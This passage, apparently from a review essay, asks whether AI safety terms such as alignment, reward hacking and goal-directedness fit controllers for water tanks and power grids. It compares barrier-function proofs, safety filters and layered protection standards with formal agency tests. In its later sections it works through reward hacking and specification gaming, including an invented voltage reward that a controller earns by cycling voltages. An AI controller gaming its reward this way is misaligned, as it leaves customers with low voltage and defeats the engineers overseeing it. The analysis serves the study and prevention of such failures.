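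Ames and colleagues give the theorem behind this. If the function meets certain mathematical conditions, any reasonably smooth controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the plant inside the limit. Under mild assumptions the converse also holds, so a function of this kind exists wherever some controller can keep the plant safe. The theorem doesn't depend on how the controller computes its output or on any belief about its goals, and this is the strongest point in the engineers' favour. The same guarantee applies under the same conditions to a proportional-integral (PI) loop, an MPC controller and a neural network.

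The guarantee holds only if some action satisfies the inequality. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) explains intuitively that, at each state, some available input must be able to keep the margin from shrinking too fast. This is always possible at the tank's upper limit, because the controller can turn the pump off, but it may not be possible at the lower limit. Suppose the town draws 250 cubic metres an hour during a two-hour morning peak and the pump can deliver only 200. The level then falls by half a metre an hour even with the pump at full power. A tank that starts the peak at 2.7 metres is within its limits, but it will fall below the lower limit of 2.5 metres after 24 minutes whatever the controller does. To stay within its limits throughout the peak, it has to start at 3.5 metres or higher.

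Control theorists therefore distinguish the states that the limits permit from the safe set, which contains only those from which the controller can also avoid breaking a limit later. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a safe set as a subset of the permitted states, one that the plant need never leave. An operator who watches only the limits would see nothing wrong at 2.7 metres.

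Grids need more elaborate versions of the same mathematics. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, set limits of half a hertz either side of the nominal frequency and 5% either side of the nominal voltage. Their margin for a voltage v, as a fraction of nominal, is (v − 0.95)(1.05 − v), which is positive at 1.04 and negative at 1.06. Voltages are harder to handle because, in standard grid models, they follow from a balance of power across the whole network and have no equation of motion. Earlier barrier methods for grids removed that balance to simplify the model, and so lost the voltage limits, but *Power System CBFs* keeps it. The paper also criticises engineers' practice of checking grid controllers almost exclusively by simulating a handful of disturbances, which leaves all others unchecked.

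### Safety filters and independent layers

A barrier condition can also correct a controller that somebody else designed. A safety filter takes the action that the controller requests, written k(x), and finds the closest action u that satisfies the inequality:

minimise ½ ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

For the tank, the filter passes the smaller of the requested flow and the flow limit. If an MPC controller requests 200 cubic metres an hour at 3.6 metres because the price is about to rise, the filter allows 120. If the controller requests 90, the filter passes 90. Albustami and colleagues put such a filter around existing grid controllers. They also compute in advance an envelope containing every state the filtered grid could reach if forecasts were wrong by up to a stated amount. They demonstrated the combination on two standard test networks, the larger with 39 nodes, far fewer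 than a national grid has.

Industrial plants have long relied on the principle that a plant's control equipment should not be the only equipment that keeps it safe. A separate safety system, with its own sensor, logic and valve or switch, brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. This principle is central to two international standards. IEC 61508 covers safety functions carried out by electrical and programmable equipment in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Electricity networks apply the same principle with protective relays.

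The standards grade such functions by how often they may fail when needed. For a function that is seldom needed, safety integrity level 1 allows one failure in every 10 to 100 demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4. Suppose the tank's controller overfills it once in ten years, and an independent float switch that stops the pump fails once in 100 demands. The tank should then overflow about once in 1,000 years. The float switch works the same way whether the controller overfilled the tank because of a wrong threshold, a poor forecast or a gamed reward. For software in the protective layer itself, IEC 61508's tables of techniques rate the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from level 2 upwards.

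The multiplication works only if the layers are independent. If the float switch and the controller shared one level sensor, a single fault would defeat both. Leveson would add that counting failures misses accidents like the one at the English reactor, where every part worked. She and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe control action even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard will not work as intended. Engineers disagree about how far reliability figures show that a plant is safe, but they argue in terms of hazards, constraints and layers, without referring to what a controller wants.

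### What talk of goals may hide

A second group of critics goes further and argues that the AI vocabulary does harm. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared part of Amodei and colleagues' 2016 list of AI safety problems with real accidents. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person supposed to watch the road was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to review how their drivers behaved but rarely used it, though AI researchers might classify the accident as "absent supervision", the problem of a system acting while no one is there to correct it.

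Raji and Dobbe report that US investigators named the company's inadequate safety culture as the official cause. Dobbe's 2022 chapter states the finding more exactly, giving the operator's conduct as the probable cause and the company's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. In both accounts, the investigators looked well beyond the software. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the AI vocabulary captures some of what goes wrong but leaves out engineering practice, the people who work with a system and the organisation around them. Because they chose a few cases, mostly from road transport and medicine, their paper shows that the vocabulary can miss causes but not how often it does.

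Talk of a controller's goal can also hide the decisions that people built into it. Leveson's slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, separate a system's goals from its constraints, which limit how people may reach those goals. A reward function usually merges the two. Dobbe objects in a 2022 chapter that it combines many dangerous situations into one number without describing any of them. Suppose the tank's reward gives one point for every five minutes within the limits and subtracts a tenth of a point per kilowatt-hour. The controller will then let the tank go outside the limits for five minutes whenever that saves more than 10 kilowatt-hours. Somebody chose that exchange rate, perhaps without noticing, and saying only that the controller "wants cheap electricity" leaves out that choice.

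The wording used to describe a failure may affect who is held responsible for it. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticises an international report on AI safety for describing malfunctions as a source of "unintended harm" to or by users. Dobbe argues that once developers know how a system tends to fail, its failures are foreseeable, and preventing them is the job of those who build and deploy it. The phrase "unintended harm" encourages people to blame whoever was nearest, who at a waterworks would probably be the night operator. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this effect a "moral crumple zone".

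Critics of the fear that AI is "out of control" argue that people have credited new machines with a will of their own since the Industrial Revolution, especially when they did not understand how the machines worked. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in the 1970s that specific people are always behind a technology that seems to run by itself. In a utility, one person wrote the controller's reward, another bought the software, and a third may have cut the night shift, but a report that begins "the controller gamed its reward" names none of them.

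This argument is stronger against careless use of the AI terms than against the terms themselves. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, which directs attention to whoever specified it. The term "requirements flaw" doesn't identify who wrote the requirement either. The critics' warning is plausible but untested. They have documented investigations that blamed operators too readily, but none at a utility that went wrong because someone used the term "reward hacking".

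The risk of a wrong repair is easier to demonstrate, because "alignment" has several meanings. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024) lists six problems that people call by that name, including preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI good at solving problems as specified, and ensuring that AI leads to desirable results for society in the long term. A controller that holds the tank at 2.01 metres is aligned in one of these senses, because it solves its problem as specified, but not in another, because the town lacks water for fires. An engineer who learns only that the controller is "misaligned" cannot tell whether to improve the optimiser or change what it optimises, and a better optimiser would make matters worse.

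### The language of rules and guidance

Lawmakers and public agencies have mostly used engineering terms for controllers in utilities. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, an AI system counts as high-risk if its provider intends it as a "safety component" in managing the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act generally defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, its preamble narrows the term to systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems for monitoring water pressure.

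An AI program that watches for dangerous pressure would therefore be high-risk, while one that only schedules the pumps might not be. The two-threshold rule is not AI under the Act, because it only carries out instructions that a person wrote. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, show that the system is accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The preamble mentions alignment with human intent, but as a concern about the most capable general-purpose models.

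In a 2025 brief, Dobbe points out that the Act's legal articles rest on product-safety standards, and considers that basis too narrow. These standards focus on a product's technical measures, but the safety of a plant depends on how its equipment, staff and procedures work together. The Act's wording is thus closer to the engineers' than to the AI researchers', but it falls short of what Leveson's followers want.

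The main official guidance on AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in December 2025 with Australian and other partner agencies. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The agencies warn of poor data, models that grow less accurate as the plant changes, decisions that nobody can explain, and operators who lose their skills by relying on the software. They advise owners to keep people involved in decisions and to make sure the plant can keep running safely if the AI fails.

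Official usage is modest evidence that control engineering already has the right terms. Regulators prefer terms for things an inspector can check, and it is easier to check whether a stop button works than whether a controller pursues the right aim. Rules also tend to be written for technology already in service, and very few utilities run learned controllers. The wording of the rules does show that a utility can meet its present duties without the AI terms.

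### What a proof of safety takes for granted

Defenders of the AI terms can accept all of the engineers' mathematics and still reply that people have to specify what is safe. A barrier proof depends on the limits, model and measurements that people supply. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) requires that the set a barrier function protects lie inside the true safe set. People have to define that true safe set, and no calculation can add a requirement that everyone forgot. If the tank's lower limit is set at 2 metres but the fire service needs a larger reserve, the filter allows a level of 2.01 metres because the margin is positive, and the proof is correct even though the reserve is too small.

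Sensor errors can also invalidate the proof. Suppose the level is really 3.9 metres but a drifted sensor reads 3.4. The filter computes a margin of 0.6 metres instead of 0.1 and permits a rise of 0.3 metres an hour. If the water rises as fast as the filter allows, it passes 4.0 metres after about 22 minutes, while the display shows 3.5. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) is part of a line of research on making barrier functions robust to errors in the estimated state. An engineer who adds a margin for such errors still has to judge how large they can be.

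The filter also relies on a model to convert pump flow into a change of level. Suppose the model is set for a town demand of 100 cubic metres an hour, but on a holiday the town draws only 60. If the controller pumps as much as the filter allows, the level rises from 3.6 metres and passes the limit after about 49 minutes. It would settle at 4.8 metres if the walls were high enough. Ames and colleagues note that the barrier condition drives a plant back after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out, but a lasting error like this one keeps the plant outside the limit. A cautious designer would set the model for the lowest plausible demand and accept a tank that fills more slowly on ordinary days.

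The grid proofs also hold only under certain conditions. Albustami and colleagues assume that disturbances stay within known bounds, and their analysis applies only between events in which equipment switches or reaches a hard limit. Such events are most likely during a severe disturbance, when operators would most want the guarantee to hold.

Engineers can concede all these points because they already distinguish verification, checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, checking whether the specification describes what people need. A gap between what people wrote and what they wanted is a failure of validation, and "validation" is decades older as a term than "specification gaming". The AI term seems to add the prediction that a better optimiser makes such a gap more harmful.

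Even this prediction has an engineering precedent. Leveson, following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, describes how organisations under pressure to cut costs drift towards the edge of safe practice. She calls the drift an optimisation process and says that it should therefore be predictable. She was writing about people, but engineers who design optimisers expect their programs to move towards limits too. They know that the cheapest operating point usually lies on a limit, so they keep a margin from that limit, called back-off. Back-off protects the limits that somebody wrote down. Neither back-off nor the term "specification gaming" helps an engineer predict which forgotten need the optimiser will leave unmet.

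## The case that the fit depends on how goal-directed a controller is

On a third view, both sides generalise too far. Controllers differ in how goal-directed they are, so an AI term can suit one pump controller and mislead engineers about another. Anyone who uses such a term therefore has to show that the controller has the property the term assumes. AI researchers have published several ways to check for goal-directedness, four of which are specific enough to apply to grid and water equipment.

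### Four tests of agency

*Discovering Agents* counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy once its actions began to affect the world differently. The standard example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. The mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The policy change must also depend on the action's effects. If the policy still changes when the action no longer affects anything, the change had some other cause.

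Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if the level is below 2 metres, start the pump". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less well. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

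Each M is the average probability that descriptions of that kind gave to the actions the system took. Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The odds favoured "device" by more than 200 million to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and "agent" by about 940 to one when it went straight to a balloon.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much the assumption of a goal improves predictions. For a single decision with *n* possible actions, their score is

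score = max over β of E[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

Here π_β(a | s) is the probability that a system pursuing the goal would take action *a* in situation *s*. The number β describes how reliably the system pursues the goal, and the method uses the value that best predicts the system's actions. The second term subtracts the success of random guessing. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A system scores zero if it acts at random or cannot affect the goal.

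*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four properties that make a system more agentic. People give it a goal without stating how to reach it (underspecification), it affects the world without a person in between (directness of impact), it acts as if it were designed to achieve a measurable objective (goal-directedness), and its decisions depend on one another over a long period (long-term planning). Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues do not credit them with agency because the robots affect only the product they are making.

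### Verdicts on four controllers

None of these papers assesses a grid or water controller, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions to four cases.

The simplest controller is an inverter, the electronics that connect a solar farm to the grid. It keeps a fixed ratio of real to reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. For every 10 units of real power it delivers, it might absorb 2 units of reactive power, whatever the voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants operated with a fixed ratio before the Iberian blackout of April 2025. The other three controllers run the water tank. A proportional-integral (PI) controller holds the level at 3 metres, and a pump scheduler uses model predictive control (MPC) to minimise the electricity bill. The third is a reinforcement learning (RL) controller that engineers retrain every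 night on the latest data, as they have done with a cooling controller for buildings.

| Controller | Adapts if its actions have new effects? | Agent or device? | Goal-directedness score | Features on the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-ratio inverter | No | Device | Usually low for voltage | Direct impact |
| PI level controller | No | Close call | High for the level, if the record of actions is coarse | Direct impact, goal-directedness |
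| MPC pump scheduler | Yes, once its model includes the change | Agent | High for the bill | All four, with planning over a day or so |
| RL controller retrained daily | Not until the next retraining | Agent, if well trained | High for the reward, if well trained | All four |

The tests give their most consistent results for the inverter, and they mostly indicate that it is not goal-directed. It would keep the same ratio even if the network were rebuilt so that reactive power changed the voltage twice as much, and no goal describes its behaviour more briefly than the ratio does. It does act without a person in between, but a factory robot does too, so this is weak evidence that it is goal-directed.

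Suppose the grid needs the inverter to absorb more reactive power half the time and less the other half. If the inverter moves in the right direction only half the time, its goal-directedness score for holding the voltage is zero. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, like the mouse. It could easily reach 80%, because engineers choose the ratio to offset the rise in voltage that extra real power causes. But the inverter would also score 0.19 if it moved in the wrong direction 80% of the time, because MacDermott and colleagues treat consistently defeating a goal as just as goal-directed as pursuing it. They mention that a minus sign for performance worse than chance would fix this. Even with that correction, the score would mostly reflect how well someone's chosen ratio suits local conditions.

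The tests' results differ most for the PI controller. *Discovering Agents* considers a thermostat whose heater has been replaced with a cooler. The thermostat keeps switching the device on when the room is cold, so it fails the adaptation test. A PI controller wired to a pump that empties the tank would fail too, because it would empty the tank faster as the level fell.

A worn pump is a harder case. If the pump delivers only half the flow requested, the accumulated error grows until the controller requests twice as much, and the level returns to 3 metres. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system adapts depends on which changes an observer counts. The PI controller adapts if changes in its output count, but not if only changes in its formula do. The adaptation test requires a change in the formula, so the controller still fails it.

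Orseau and colleagues place a thermostat on the "knife edge" between device and agent, because the rule "start heating below this temperature" and the goal "keep the temperature close to this" are about equally simple. The same is true of the PI formula. Such controllers rate as more goal-directed on the goal-directedness score, because it measures prediction under the conditions that actually occur. Someone who assumes that the controller pursues a level of 3 metres can usually predict whether it will raise or lower the flow. Predicting the exact flow is harder, since the goal does not include the gains. The score therefore depends on how finely engineers record the actions.

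The MPC scheduler passes every test, but it passes the first only conditionally. If operators update its model to show that the pump now delivers half as much, the next plan starts pumping earlier. If they don't, the scheduler keeps planning with the wrong flow, and only the new level reading at each step limits the damage. *Discovering Agents* requires that the change reach the system in a form it can respond to, so the scheduler passes the first test once someone, or an automatic refit, has corrected the model.

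The RL controller fails the adaptation test between retrainings because its policy is frozen, although its behaviour may look thoroughly goal-directed. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well without looking ahead. As with Dennett's chess computer, the network's moves are far simpler to predict from the goal of winning than from its mechanism. The same would be true of a well-trained pump policy.

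The adaptation test thus favours MPC, which need not learn anything, over a learned policy that stays fixed between retrainings. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn the test into a scale that ranks systems in a similar order. They grade systems on how they generate actions, represent the outcomes of those actions, and adapt when the outcomes change. Their thermostat has no model of outcomes and does not adapt. A pump scheduler has an explicit model, but a frozen neural network may or may not contain one. By this standard, it is a mistake to reserve the AI terms for machine learning.

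Researchers know that these tests conflict. *Discovering Agents* criticises the device comparison for considering only what a system actually does, which lets an accidental success, such as the rock in the pipe, pass for an agent. The paper also says the comparison works poorly when a system has very few possible behaviours, because every description is then short. A pump that is either on or off is close to this case.

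MacDermott and Everitt worked on both the adaptation test and the goal-directedness score, and they and their colleagues have since criticised the adaptation test. It gives only a yes or no answer, which can change for the same mouse depending on which variables the modeller labels as adjustable mechanisms. But they concede that their own score can mislead when conditions change. For the tank policy that follows the clock, the goals "fill the tank by seven" and "fill the tank before demand rises" may predict its actions equally well until a holiday changes when demand rises.

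The score also cannot be judged against one threshold for all controllers, because it grows with the number of decisions. A scheduler that makes 24 on-or-off decisions a day and always chooses the one best plan scores 24 × 0.69, or about 16.6. With a decision every five minutes, the maximum is about 200. A water utility could therefore raise its scheduler's score twelvefold by changing the time step from an hour to five minutes.

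### Where the controller ends

The RL controller passes the adaptation test only if its training process counts as part of it. Suppose the pump loses half its capacity at nine in the morning. The policy stays the same all day, but that night's training includes the day's data, and the next policy may start pumping earlier.

*Discovering Agents* accepts this result as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But an engineer who retunes the PI gains every spring, or resets the inverter's ratio after the network changes, does for those controllers what a nightly training run does for the RL controller. If training makes the RL controller an agent, then every well-maintained controller, taken together with its engineer, is also an agent, and the label no longer distinguishes one controller from another.

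Abel and colleagues argue that no fact about the machinery determines where a system ends. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which an observer can treat as part of the person or the surroundings. In a learned controller, an observer might draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers.

A utility can decide where to draw the controller's boundary based on what it wants to know. A technician who wants to know what the pump will do this afternoon needs to consider only the frozen policy. A manager who wants to know whether a fault will return next month has to include the training process, because it will have produced about thirty new policies by then. Abel and colleagues leave the choice of boundary open but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide it.

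In the scheme of Chin and colleagues, the entity that sets goals and the system that pursues them can overlap to any extent. An engineer belongs to both, because the person who retunes the gains can also change the setpoint, whereas a training run belongs only to the system, because it can change the policy but not the reward. If the fire service complains about its missing reserve, an engineer can raise the lower limit, even though no specification mentioned fires. A training run can use only the reward and the data, so any improvement it makes is in the score, and it may reduce the reserve further. Combining a controller with whatever adapts it therefore gives different results depending on whether a person or a program does the adapting.

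Dobbe and other critics of the AI terms fear that calling the RL controller an agent could excuse the people who chose its reward. Chan and colleagues reply that agency in their sense does not shift responsibility, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They add that people who rule out agency in software altogether will not recognise when they are handing decisions over to it. A utility that retrains its controller every night has to decide who, if anyone, reviews each new policy.

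### Whether the degrees belong to the controller or to its description

Several recent papers argue against measuring goal-directedness at all. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a direct reply to MacDermott and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such a score is not objective and measures only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their objections concerns how narrowly to define a goal, since a tennis player's behaviour may fit "win the match" and "win the match in under *n* minutes" equally well. A tank controller's behaviour may likewise fit both "hold the level near 3 metres" and "hold it near 3 metres while electricity is cheap".

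They also object that the method assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. The same problem would arise with two pump schedulers that share a well if each had to forecast the other's plan.

A theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that mental states are too easy to ascribe. An observer chooses a "good set" of states, such as room temperatures between 19 and 25 °C. This set closely resembles the control engineer's safe set. The regulator succeeds if, from some starting states, it and its surroundings stay in the good set indefinitely. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any regulator that succeeds as having beliefs about its environment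 and updating them as readings arrive. The beliefs may be trivial, however, and a different observer could ascribe different ones. Even the two-threshold rule has beliefs in this sense if it keeps the tank within its limits, so having beliefs does not distinguish a sophisticated controller from a simple one.

Abel and colleagues sharpen the same worry with the example of a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees, which behaves exactly as if its goal were to set the room to 20 degrees. They also cite a classic result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour never determines a goal without some further principle.

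These objections are strongest against the claim that a controller has a single true degree of agency, and weaker against comparisons made for a stated purpose with stated variables. Virgo and colleagues themselves say that the interpretation is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make it possible are real properties of the system. Engineers can also study a pump controller far more thoroughly than AI researchers can study a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions under which experiments can identify a goal: the observer sees everything relevant and can design the test conditions, and the agent optimises and generalises perfectly. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these assumptions, but an MPC scheduler with three inputs and a simulator comes much closer, because an engineer can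 try almost any combination of level, price and hour.

Researchers have also tried to separate pursuing a goal from being able to reach it. Everitt and colleagues (2025), whose method Rajcic and Søgaard describe, first measure a system's abilities in controlled conditions, then compare its behaviour on a task with the best those abilities allow. In language models, the resulting measure of goal-directedness differed measurably from task performance. The same approach would help in assessing a controller that misses its setpoint every morning because its pump is too small, however hard it runs.

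Controllers that differ can also behave alike. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), outside constraints may prevent a system from acting as it otherwise could. A safety filter is such a constraint, so an aggressive scheduler and a cautious one may pump the same amount of water behind a strict filter. To tell them apart, engineers would have to record the flows each scheduler requested as well as the flows the filter allowed.

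### The same change in four controllers

If goal-directedness really comes in degrees, controllers with different degrees of it should fail differently. To test this, suppose the town draws a steady 100 cubic metres an hour and has two wells, A and B. Well A is cheaper to pump, so it has been supplying all the water and is slowly running dry. Operators now cap it at 50 cubic metres an hour. In this example a timetable replaces the inverter, because both act without measuring the result.

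The timetable keeps well A's pump running. The tank receives 50 cubic metres an hour too little, so its level falls by half a metre an hour until somebody intervenes.

The PI controller, which operates only well A's pump, also leaves the tank short of water, so its accumulated error grows. With the gains used earlier, its output after two hours is set to 225 cubic metres an hour, but the pump delivers only 50. When operators lift the cap, the controller keeps the pump running hard after the level has passed 3 metres, because the accumulated error takes time to shrink. Engineers call this integral windup and have standard remedies for it.

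The MPC scheduler takes the missing 50 cubic metres from well B as soon as operators enter the cap in its limits. This protects the town's supply, but if well B can't sustain that flow and has no cap of its own, the scheduler moves the damage from one well to the other.

The RL controller may fail like the timetable on the first day, because its training data contained no cap. After retraining, it can learn to use well B and may then cause the same damage as the scheduler.

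These differences are physical, and they match the adaptation test. A controller that passes the test can compensate for a change, so it can turn a partial repair into a new fault elsewhere. The other tests predict less. The PI controller and the scheduler can both score high on goal-directedness, and the frozen RL policy and the scheduler both count as agents in the device comparison, but the controllers in each pair respond differently to the cap. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says a thermostat is not an agent because it has nothing to weigh and cannot choose when to act. This is close to the difference that matters for the wells, where the scheduler can switch to a second source but the PI controller has only one pump.

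An engineer could have predicted all four outcomes without mentioning agency. The scheduler has a free variable, the flow from well B, and its objective includes no cost for draining that well. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, suggest that the overlap is general. They define agency as authority to change parts of the controller while it runs, and divide it into five levels:

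1. The control law is fixed.
2. The controller adapts its own parameters.
3. It chooses among prepared strategies or tools.
4. It rearranges how its components connect.
5. It revises its own objective or designs new control structures.

By Eslami and Yu's definitions, the inverter, the PI controller and an MPC scheduler with a fixed model are all at level 1, where a system may be fully autonomous but has no agency. The RL controller is at level 2 because of its nightly retraining, and a scheduler would be at level 2 if it refitted its own model. This ranking conflicts with the adaptation test, which the fixed-model scheduler passes when an engineer edits its model. Eslami and Yu count only changes that the controller makes itself, so they do not have to decide whether the engineer is part of the system.

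Each level in this scheme introduces a new way for the system to become unstable. Slow adaptation is safe by itself, and so is switching between controllers if each runs for long enough, but the two can interact to cause instability, and delays make the problem worse. A utility that retrains its policy every night and also lets software switch to a simpler fallback controller would need to analyse both together. The levels therefore mark real differences in how controllers fail, at least in this scheme. But the failures are instabilities, which control engineers already study, and the higher levels correspond to classes of system that already have names in control theory.

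On the middle position, "specification gaming" suits the scheduler, which searches for a better score at every step, and the RL controller together with its training process, which searches every night. "Goal misgeneralisation" suits only a learned policy, such as the one that follows the clock. Neither term suits the inverter or the PI controller, because neither device would respond to a change in what its ratio or setpoint achieves.

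## Whether reward hacking explains failures of learned controllers

Reward hacking should be easiest to find in learned controllers, because training searches for whatever earns the most reward. If the term explains failures that engineers would otherwise misread, trials of these controllers should contain examples. Many of the trials ran only in simulation. In one well-documented pair of live trials, learned controllers managed the cooling of large buildings, where the pumps, sensors and limits resemble those of a waterworks.

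### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards. The true reward measures what people want, and the proxy is the reward that the designer writes down. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. In symbols, there must be two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

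Here J is the total discounted reward that a policy can expect to collect.

A reward that leaves something out is not always hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three equally. A reward of one point for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A reward of one point each for the attic and the bedroom still omits the kitchen, but it is not hackable, because a worse choice of rooms never scores higher than a better one.

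That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine days in ten. On average, the second policy is worth 1.9 rooms a day to the owner and the first is worth 1, but the two-room reward gives the second 0.9 points and the first 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a controller may follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

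Almost every reward an engineer could write for a pump is therefore hackable. Skalse and colleagues point out that this by no means guarantees that hacking will occur.

The definition is more useful for judging repairs, because it depends on which policies the controller can choose. For the tank whose reward omits the fire service's reserve, the pair is unhackable while the controller can choose only 2.5, 3 or 3.5 metres, but becomes hackable once it can also choose 2.01. Raising the lower limit therefore removes the problem without changing the reward. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that people who rely on rewards have to prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation.

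The formal definition also compares the proxy and true rewards in the same environment. A controller that scores well in a faulty simulator but badly on the real plant is not reward hacking in this sense, because it has not raised its proxy reward on the plant. Its behavior could still be specification gaming under Krakovna and colleagues' broader definition.

### A voltage reward that pays for going in circles

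A reward for controlling grid voltages is easy to get slightly wrong. Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, object to rewards that depend only on the voltages after an action. Raising a voltage from 0.93 to 0.945 times its nominal value helps, even though the voltage is still outside the permitted band of 0.95 to 1.05. They therefore reward the controller for moving voltages towards the band and penalize it for moving them away, in proportion to the size of the movement. They also penalize every action.

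Now suppose that a designer sets the two rates unequally, so that the controller earns 1 point for each 0.01 that a voltage moves towards the band and loses 0.5 for each 0.01 that it moves away. Raising a voltage from 0.92 to 0.95 earns 3 points and letting it fall back loses 1.5, so each round trip earns 1.5. A controller that corrected the voltage once and then left it alone would earn only 3 points, because keeping the voltage in the band earns nothing. With one action every five minutes, a controller could instead make 144 round trips a day and earn 216 points, although it would leave customers with low voltage half the time.

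A penalty for each action helps only if it is large enough. A round trip takes two actions, so a penalty above 0.75 per action makes this one lose points. A deeper swing, from 0.90 to 0.95 and back, earns 2.5 points before penalties, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.25. Ending the attempt once every voltage is in the band, as Thayer and Overbye do, would not remove the incentive either. They allow ten actions per attempt on their smallest grid, enough for five round trips between 0.92 and 0.94. Without an action penalty, those trips would earn 5 points, more than the 3 for solving the problem.

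Equal rates remove the profit from every such cycle. If the controller pays 1 point for each 0.01 away from the band, the trip from 0.92 to 0.95 and back earns 3 and costs 3. This is a simple case of potential-based reward shaping, in which a designer adds a bonus equal to the change in some function of the plant's state. Here the function Φ is minus the distance from the band, in units of 0.01, so it is −3 at 0.92 and 0 at 0.95. With a discount factor γ, the bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

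F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding a bonus of this form to a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. An engineer can therefore check whether a progress bonus has this form. The unequal rates don't have it, because the controller gains 1.5 points when the voltage returns to its starting point, even though every function of the state is back at its original value.

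The theorem ensures that the bonus does not distort the original reward, but the bonus does not correct flaws in that reward either. Without discounting, a controller that leaves a voltage at 0.92 all day and corrects it in the last five minutes gets the same 3 points from the bonus as one that corrects it at once. The designer therefore still has to reward time spent inside the band, and if that main reward leaves out wear on the equipment, the shaped reward will too.

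Thayer and Overbye did see a controller go round in circles, but not because of reward hacking. They rebuilt an earlier controller, called GridMind, whose reward was 100 points when every voltage was in the band and a penalty of 50 or 100 otherwise. With one line out of service on a 14-node test grid, it solved 83.8% of 5,000 test cases. When its first action failed, it sometimes repeated that action or cycled through the same sequence until the attempt ended. Unlike the invented hack, this lowered the controller's score, because GridMind's reward gave no points for movement and every unsuccessful step lost at least 50. Thayer and Overbye then changed the algorithm so that it could take each action only once per attempt. In a harder set of cases, with their own reward and the simplest set of measurements, this raised the success rate from 13% to 39%.

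### Stronger controllers and worse outcomes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the prediction that a better optimiser makes a slightly wrong specification more harmful, using four simulated tasks: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, along with the rewards they treated as true. Some faulty rewards weighted a consideration wrongly, others measured it by the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area.

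Pan and colleagues varied the controllers' abilities by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the measurements. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly because the controller switched to a different strategy.

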